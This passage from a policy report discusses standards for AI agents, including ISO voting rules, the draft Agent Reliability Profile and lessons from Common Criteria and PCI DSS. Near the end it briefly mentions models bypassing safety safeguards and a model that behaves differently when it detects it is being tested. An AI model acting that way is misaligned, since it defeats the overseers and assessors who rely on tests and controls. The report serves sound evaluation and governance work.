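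Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Embedded evaluators can see failed tests and internal disagreements that a published report might omit. But they depend on the company for access, and OpenAI's November agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information. Under a voluntary arrangement, evaluators also can't stop a release unless the company gives them that power.

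### Dividing the decision between parties

No single party is well placed to answer all three questions, so most current proposals divide the work.

| Arrangement | Tolerable harm | Test methods | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies decide and government verifies | Companies | Companies | Consumer and safety groups |
| An industry body tests models | The industry | The body's experts | Critics of self-regulation, and small competitors |
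| The state sets standards and licensed verifiers test | The state | Verifiers | Software companies, and small firms that must pay for tests |

The first arrangement resembles SB 53. It produces information quickly and uses the developers' expertise, but government can only check whether companies' claims are true. A company could honestly report a leak rate that its customers would find unacceptable.

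*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. An industry body could pay for good engineers and update its tests faster than a legislature could. But its members would share an interest in tests they can all pass, and large members might favour requirements that small rivals can't afford to meet. Public supervision helps only if the supervisor knows enough to reject a weak standard.

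California's advisers proposed the third arrangement in November 2026. The state government says that it, rather than companies, should set baseline standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verifiers would turn those standards into tests and give regulators their full findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The plan concerns developers of advanced models, and legislators would have to pass it. Wiblin, who campaigns for the plan, says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the incoming governor has promised to follow through on it.

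The same division could work for the shop. A public body could allow at most one leak in 10,000 refund requests, with 95% confidence. Assessors would decide what counts as a leak, how to choose the test requests and how to check that reviewers notice leaks. The shop could set a stricter limit, such as one in 30,000, but not a looser one. It would also decide whether the agent was still worth using.

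Software companies would reasonably object to this plan. BSA argues that assessment methods are still immature and that states should build on international standards instead of creating their own. If each state wrote its own standards, an agent sold in all 50 could face 50 slightly different tests. A national minimum would reduce these differences but not eliminate them, because ARI and its allies want states to remain free to set stricter requirements.

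Small businesses would object to the price. If an outside assessment cost, say, $100,000 a year, it would take more than 90% of the $109,500 that the shop saves on ordinary errors. The vendor could instead pay an assessor to test a standard setup that hundreds of shops use, so that each shop would check only its own permissions and data. A regulator could also require outside assessment only where a failure could do great harm, and inspect a random sample of the other systems.

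Some customers would object that one leak in 10,000 is too many, and an economist might reply that the limit will exclude agents whose other benefits outweigh a few extra leaks. Better tests can't settle this disagreement, so a publicly accountable body should set the limit. Until one does, the shop could publish its limit and the reasons for it, ask a consumer group to challenge them, and let someone outside the company choose the assessor.

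## How can organisations agree on a shared standard?

The shop can publish its limit on data leaks, but its business partners may not know what it counts as a leak. The shop might count only cases where a customer sees someone else's data, while its insurer also counts every time the agent opens the wrong record. If the insurer, the payment company and an online marketplace each required 30,000 clean requests under their own test, the shop could spend three months on testing that would take one month under a shared standard.

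In May 2025 the non-profit MLCommons co-hosted a meeting on nearly the same problem, which 34 organisations attended. MLCommons (2025) asked people what evaluations they would need before deciding whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund.

### What consensus means

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the standards that companies share across borders. Their joint rules, ISO/IEC (2026), define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important interested group. The people running the process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, which *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guide from the European standards body CEN, defines as a vote with nobody against.

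The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed, and the objectors can appeal. A consumer group that rejected a limit of one leak in 10,000 requests could therefore slow a standard for refund agents but not veto it.

A full international standard normally goes through these stages:

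| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries on the committee vote, usually over 12 weeks | Two thirds of those voting approve, and at least four or five countries supply experts |
| Preparation | The experts write a working draft | The experts reach consensus |
| Committee | National standards bodies comment on each draft, usually for eight weeks | The chair judges that the participating countries have reached consensus |
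| Enquiry | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | Two thirds of votes from participating countries are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text over six weeks | The same majorities as at the enquiry stage |
| Publication | ISO or IEC publishes the standard within six weeks | |

Suppose 30 participating countries vote at the enquiry stage, 21 for the draft and nine against. Although 70% are in favour, the draft fails if no other countries vote, because 30% of all votes are against it. If ten other countries vote in favour, the share against falls to 22.5% and the draft passes. Abstentions and votes against the draft that give no technical reason don't count.

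The usual voting and comment periods alone take 38 weeks. ISO and IEC cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year. For subjects that are still developing, a committee can publish a *technical specification*, which skips the enquiry vote. If the need is urgent, it can issue a *publicly available specification*, which may be a document an outside organisation has already written. A drawback of these faster routes is that ISO and IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject.

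### Words, tests and limits

Organisations can agree on what a leak is without agreeing on how to test for leaks or how many are acceptable. Definitions are usually the easiest to settle, since a company can adopt one without changing its agent. Test methods are harder because they cost money and may favour some products. For example, a vendor whose agent handles gift cards poorly will want a test that includes few of them.

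Limits are the hardest part to agree on, partly because the same failure does more harm in some places than in others. Suppose an online pharmacy also handles 1,000 requests a day, but a leak of medical data costs it $50,000 instead of $5,000. To keep the expected cost at $500 a day, it needs a limit of one leak in 100,000 requests, ten times stricter than the shop's. Applying the shop's limit to both businesses would give the pharmacy's customers too little protection, but under the pharmacy's limit the shop would need 300 days of clean requests to show that it complies.

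Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, found similar variety among 18 senior practitioners who build software with AI or put AI into their products. An architect of driver-assistance systems aimed for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. Someone at a software services firm described AI as a brilliant junior engineer whose work needed constant checking. The researchers conclude that the same arrangement can be healthy in one organisation and harmful in another, so they reject a single maturity scale for all organisations.

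A standard's limits also determine which vendors can sell their agents. If a standard allowed one leak in 10,000 requests, a vendor whose agent leaked once in 5,000 would lose customers, so it would have a reason to oppose the limit even if it accepted the definition and the test. General principles are much easier to support. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that six banks published joint principles for agents that shop and pay. The principles aim to give customers choice and control while keeping payments safe, which a bank could endorse whatever rate of mistaken payments it tolerates.

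Without a common limit, organisations could still make progress if each stated its own limit in a common form. The pharmacy could then see at once that the shop's agent wasn't good enough for medical data.

### The Agent Reliability Profile

The Agent Reliability Profile, a working draft that Hsu and colleagues circulated in September 2026, takes this approach for financial services. An institution states a narrow claim about one deployment, that it is reliable at a given autonomy level, in a given field of use, for given kinds of action and under given controls. In symbols, the scope of the claim is

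*S* = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*),

where *T* is the autonomy level, *O* the field of use, *A*⁺ the permitted actions, *A*⁻ the prohibited actions and *C* the controls. The full Profile adds the evidence, the floors, the conditions under which the claim expires, and the identity of whoever issued it.

The field of use includes the customers, data, jurisdiction and consequences of failure as well as the task. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate uses, from handling complaints to making margin calls, and expect the list to grow. Each entry in a Profile also has a label showing whether someone measured it, checked it against the live settings, took it from a document or merely vouched for it.

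Their coding agent shows how the parts fit together:

| Part of the claim | Coding agent | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Level 2: it does work with several steps, but a person approves every merge into protected code and every release | Approval logs show that people accept changes by reflex |
| Field of use | Certain internal software services, under the institution's normal rules for changing code | The agent carries on after a task leaves this field |
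| Actions | It may read code, run tests, and draft and propose changes. It may not merge or release code, change access controls or open secrets | Its login allows actions outside the permitted list |
| Controls | Human approval to merge, a login with minimal access, and full logging | A control appears in the documents but not in the running system |

During testing, the agent must also attempt no catastrophic action, recognise requests outside its field often enough, and recover from every tool failure. The claim doesn't cover software that customers use, so a team that moved the agent from an internal expenses tool to the bank's mobile app would need a new assessment, even with the same model and reviewers.

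The ban on catastrophic attempts is less strict than it sounds because the example doesn't set a test length, and a short test will usually miss a rare failure. Two banks could therefore meet the same minimum standard with very different evidence. They would also have to agree on which actions are catastrophic.

### Three levels of assurance

A Profile has the same parts however strong the evidence is. The assurance level shows who has checked the claim:

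| Assurance level | Who checks | Evidence that the coding agent can't merge code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asserted | Nobody runs a test. Staff compile documents and settings, and a named owner signs | The policy forbids merging, and the login settings appear to match |
| 2. Validated | The institution tests the agent in its own environment | Staff try to get the agent to merge code, and the system refuses |
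| 3. Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests in the same environment | An outsider gets the same result and signs a report |

Each part of the claim can have a different level, and the weakest sets the overall one:

overall level = min(*L*ᴛ, *L*ₒ, *L*ₐ, *L*ᴄ),

where the four values are the levels for autonomy, field of use, actions and controls. Suppose an outside assessor has verified the coding agent's controls and actions, the bank has tested its field of use, and nobody has examined the approval logs. The levels are 3, 3, 2 and 1. Their average is 2.25, but the overall level is 1. This stops a bank from paying for independent tests of the easy parts and advertising the whole deployment as verified. Readers can still see all four values.

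A high assurance level means better evidence, not necessarily a safer agent, because an assessor can verify that a limit holds even if it is far too loose.

### Comparing agents across institutions

Tests in each institution's own environment don't produce comparable scores. Suppose agent X gets 1% of simple refunds and 10% of disputes wrong, while agent Y gets 0.5% and 6% wrong. X works in a shop where 90% of requests are simple refunds and the rest are disputes, so its overall error rate is 1.9%. Y works in a shop where only half are simple refunds, so its overall error rate is 3.25%. X has the lower overall rate, although Y is better at both kinds of request.

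Hsu and colleagues propose a separate benchmark. An independent assessor would run agents through the same environment with a hidden and changing set of scenarios. A Profile would record the result separately from its assurance level, because a shared environment can't reproduce every institution's data, tools and staff. The benchmark might be especially useful to a small bank that couldn't afford its own tests, but it would be the most expensive part of the scheme to build.

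MLCommons has already compared AI hardware through its MLPerf tests, which it told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, measure how fast the hardware trains and runs models. But speed is much easier to define than whether an agent stays within its authority.

### Would two institutions use the same words?

In the first test of the Profile, reviewers at different institutions would classify the same example deployments without running an agent. The vocabulary would pass if they described each deployment in the same words. They might easily disagree. For example, if the shop holds every refund for a day, one reviewer could call a refund an irreversible payment and another could call it a transaction that staff can still cancel.

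The draft sets no pass mark, and the raw percentage of matching answers can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each place 70% of deployments at autonomy level 2 and 30% at level 3. If they did so at random, they would agree 58% of the time. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the reviewers agreed on 80% of deployments, their score would be only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the categories predict accidents. Hsu and colleagues list whether they do as a question for later research.

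Their programme has five phases:

1. Agree on the vocabulary.
2. Have institutions write level 1 Profiles for real deployments and measure the effort. The programme can stop here if Profiles cost too much or don't help anyone make decisions.
3. Test the same deployments at level 2. Success means finding surprises, such as permissions that are broader than the policy allows.
4. Settle who qualifies as an independent assessor, how to handle conflicts of interest, and whether a central registry should check a sample of Profiles.
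5. Build a shared benchmark for one field of use.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from using the Profile. The draft offers worked examples but no completed assessments, so there is no evidence yet that Profiles are affordable, consistent or good at predicting failures. Level 3 also depends on rules for assessors that nobody has written.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. A Profile describes a deployment at one moment, which may change before anyone checks it again. Good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real work. Institutions also have reasons to describe their agents favourably, and at levels 1 and 2 they check themselves. A Profile also doesn't show whether an agent is fair, obeys consumer law or has adequate cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters to the shop because fraudsters will look for ways to make its agent leak information.

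### What other schemes certify

Organisations already use several standards and guides for AI, but a buyer can learn quite different things from each:

| Scheme | What it covers | Does it require tests of an agent's behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | No common test | A certificate from an outside auditor |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation identifies, measures and handles AI risks | It recommends measurement but sets no test or threshold | Voluntary guidance, no certificate |
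| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Work on security tests, agents' identities and ways for systems to work together | Still in development | No certificate |
| AIUC-1 | An agent product and the company's controls around it | Yes, repeatedly | A certificate, which can support insurance |
| World Economic Forum's 2026 guide | A company's decision to authorise an agent | Yes, against thresholds the company chooses | The company's own record |
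| Agentic Product Maturity Ladder | A product's performance on a particular task | Yes | A rating for the product |
| Agent Reliability Profile | One deployment | Yes, from level 2 | A signed claim with its evidence |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about an organisation's processes. Two shops that list their agents, give each one an owner and review the risks every year could both earn the certificate, even if one shop's agent leaked data once in 1,000 requests and the other's once in 100,000. An auditor would examine how the shops manage risk, but wouldn't run thousands of requests through each agent to measure how often it leaks data.

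A behavioural test, by contrast, may show that an agent rarely leaks information today, but not whether anyone will notice if an update makes leaks more common. A buyer needs both kinds of evidence, and should give the test more weight when the possible harm is severe and the process more weight when the system changes often.

Testing a product doesn't test how it is deployed either. The Maturity Ladder, a prototype from MLCommons (2025), rates a product on one task at a time and raises the rating as the product meets further reliability thresholds. MLCommons lists questions such as whether an agent can do the task and whether it will keep to the tasks it supports. A good rating could help the shop choose a vendor, but it wouldn't show whether the shop had connected the agent to the right records.

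AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the start-up that links insurance to testing. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and wider harm to society. It combines an audit of controls with tests that assessors repeat while the certificate is valid. This makes it the closest of these schemes to a working certificate for agents. But a buyer still has to check that the certified setup matches its own, and there is little public evidence on whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

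Hsu and colleagues describe how a bank could combine the different kinds of evidence. A vendor's tests show that its agent can sort out failed payments. The bank's risk committee decides that the agent may not move money, and the Profile records that limit with the evidence for it. The agent's login points to the Profile, so the payment system can confirm which deployment is calling and what it may do. A separate runtime control blocks and logs any attempt to send funds. When the vendor releases a new model, the bank suspends the Profile until someone repeats the tests.

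### Lessons from computer security

Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing the security of computer products, also separates a claim from the strength of its evidence. A manufacturer states which threats its product resists, an approved laboratory examines the claim, and a national body issues a certificate at one of seven levels. Hsu and colleagues cite the scheme as a model for their own assurance levels.

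Other countries accept these certificates because their governments agreed to recognise them and to review one another's certification bodies. Some government buyers also require them, which gives manufacturers a reason to pay for the tests. Since 2014, however, the agreement has generally required countries to recognise certificates only up to level 2, unless they have agreed on common requirements for that type of product. Countries might likewise find it easier to recognise one another's simple tests of agents than one another's judgements on complex deployments.

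A certificate could still mislead buyers who didn't read the claim behind it. Microsoft's Windows 2000 was certified at level 4 in 2002, against requirements that assumed its users were well managed and not hostile. The certificate gave buyers little information about how well the system resisted attacks from the internet, which worried most of them much more.

Testing also missed serious faults within its scope. In 2017 researchers disclosed that software on widely used Infineon security chips, some of them certified at level 5, generated weak encryption keys. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Identical copies of an AI agent create the same danger, because one fault that assessors miss can affect every organisation that relied on their assessment.

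Organisations can also get a standard accepted by enforcing it through contracts, as payment-card companies do. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and other card companies published common rules for protecting card data, known as PCI DSS. A card company can fine a bank whose merchants break the rules, and the bank can pass the fine on to the merchants. Large merchants need a formal assessment, while many small ones can assess themselves with a questionnaire.

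The rules didn't prevent large thefts from companies that had passed. In late 2013 criminals stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target, which had been certified that September. They got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. The standard may still have prevented many other thefts. To find out, researchers would have to compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones.

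After some earlier thefts, a Visa executive said in 2009 that no company had been found to comply with the rules at the time of its breach. This is weak evidence that compliance works, because investigators who looked hard enough after a breach would usually find a broken rule. If a company had to meet 200 requirements and met each one 99% of the time, independently, it would meet all of them at once only 13% of the time.

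The Profile could have the same problem. Under the draft, a claim no longer holds if the agent goes outside its stated limits. This rule is sensible as a warning to stop relying on the claim, but a vendor could use it to argue that no valid Profile had ever failed. A registry should record a failed claim when an agent breaks its limits, and keep that record after the Profile expires.

### Objections to a shared standard

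Companies may learn to pass the test without making their agents more reliable. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 scenarios and a vendor obtains 300 of them. If its agent then passes all 300 but fails 10% of the rest, its measured failure rate drops from 10% to 7%. Assessors can detect this by adding new scenarios and comparing the results, since a gap between 0% on the leaked scenarios and 10% on the new ones would be hard to explain otherwise. New scenarios are less useful against a model that can tell when it is being tested, so assessors also need evidence from real work, such as logs of blocked actions.

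Large companies may also write rules that suit them. They can send staff to meetings for three years, which a small company can't. MLCommons lists contributors to its Maturity Ladder from Microsoft, Google and ServiceNow, alongside universities and non-profits. The companies' knowledge is useful, but they also sell the products that such tests would rate. ISO says the experts who write its drafts are supposed to act independently rather than as national delegates. A non-profit group with international membership can join an ISO committee as a partner, comment on drafts and nominate experts, but it can't vote.

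Consumer groups can write competing standards instead of waiting to join the bodies that write shared ones. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* sets out nine principles based on whether a financial product works for the person using it. But competing standards would recreate some of the confusion that a shared one is meant to remove. The Responsible AI Institute, which has a separate working group on agents in finance, says every institution is now building its own tools for turning policy into evidence.

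Cost could also favour large firms. The Profiles in the draft's examples last only one month, and a small business might not be able to afford an independent test at every renewal. Under the draft, an assessor could verify a shared platform once, and the businesses using it could write cheap level 1 Profiles for their own agents. This would make the scheme affordable, but each business's overall level would still be 1, and a fault in the platform could affect them all.

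Another objection is that agreement tends to produce weak rules. For example, the strictest limits that five countries would accept might be one leak in 2,000, 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 requests, with each country willing to accept any looser limit rather than have none. If all five had to agree, the limit couldn't be stricter than one in 2,000. Under ISO's voting rules, one in 10,000 would pass with four votes to one, but one in 20,000 would get only three votes and fail. ISO's rules therefore allow a stricter limit than unanimity would, but the result can still be looser than most members want.

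A weak minimum does less damage if organisations must publish their actual results, because buyers can then ask for better results than the minimum. Companies also don't have to wait for a standard before tightening their own rules. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several banks reduced their agents' access to critical systems after the attack on Hugging Face. According to one source, banks are also limiting how long agents can run and preventing them from accessing passwords. A weak standard becomes dangerous when managers use it to justify dropping limits like these.

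The speed of AI development is the hardest problem. If a vendor replaces its model every two months, it will release 18 versions during a 36-month standards project. A standard written around one version's weaknesses would be out of date before publication. A definition of a data leak, or a rule that someone must be able to stop the agent, should last much longer. A committee could set such definitions and rules and let a smaller technical group update the test scenarios every few months.

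Even the basic categories may need revision. Many published designs for safe agents assume that an organisation can list an agent's tools in advance and that the agent can't gain new ones while it works. Hsu and colleagues make a limited exception for agents that choose tools from a controlled registry, and they recommend close scrutiny of any deployment whose owner can't produce a list. They also ask readers whether the pace and direction of AI development will make their approach obsolete and, if so, what should replace it.
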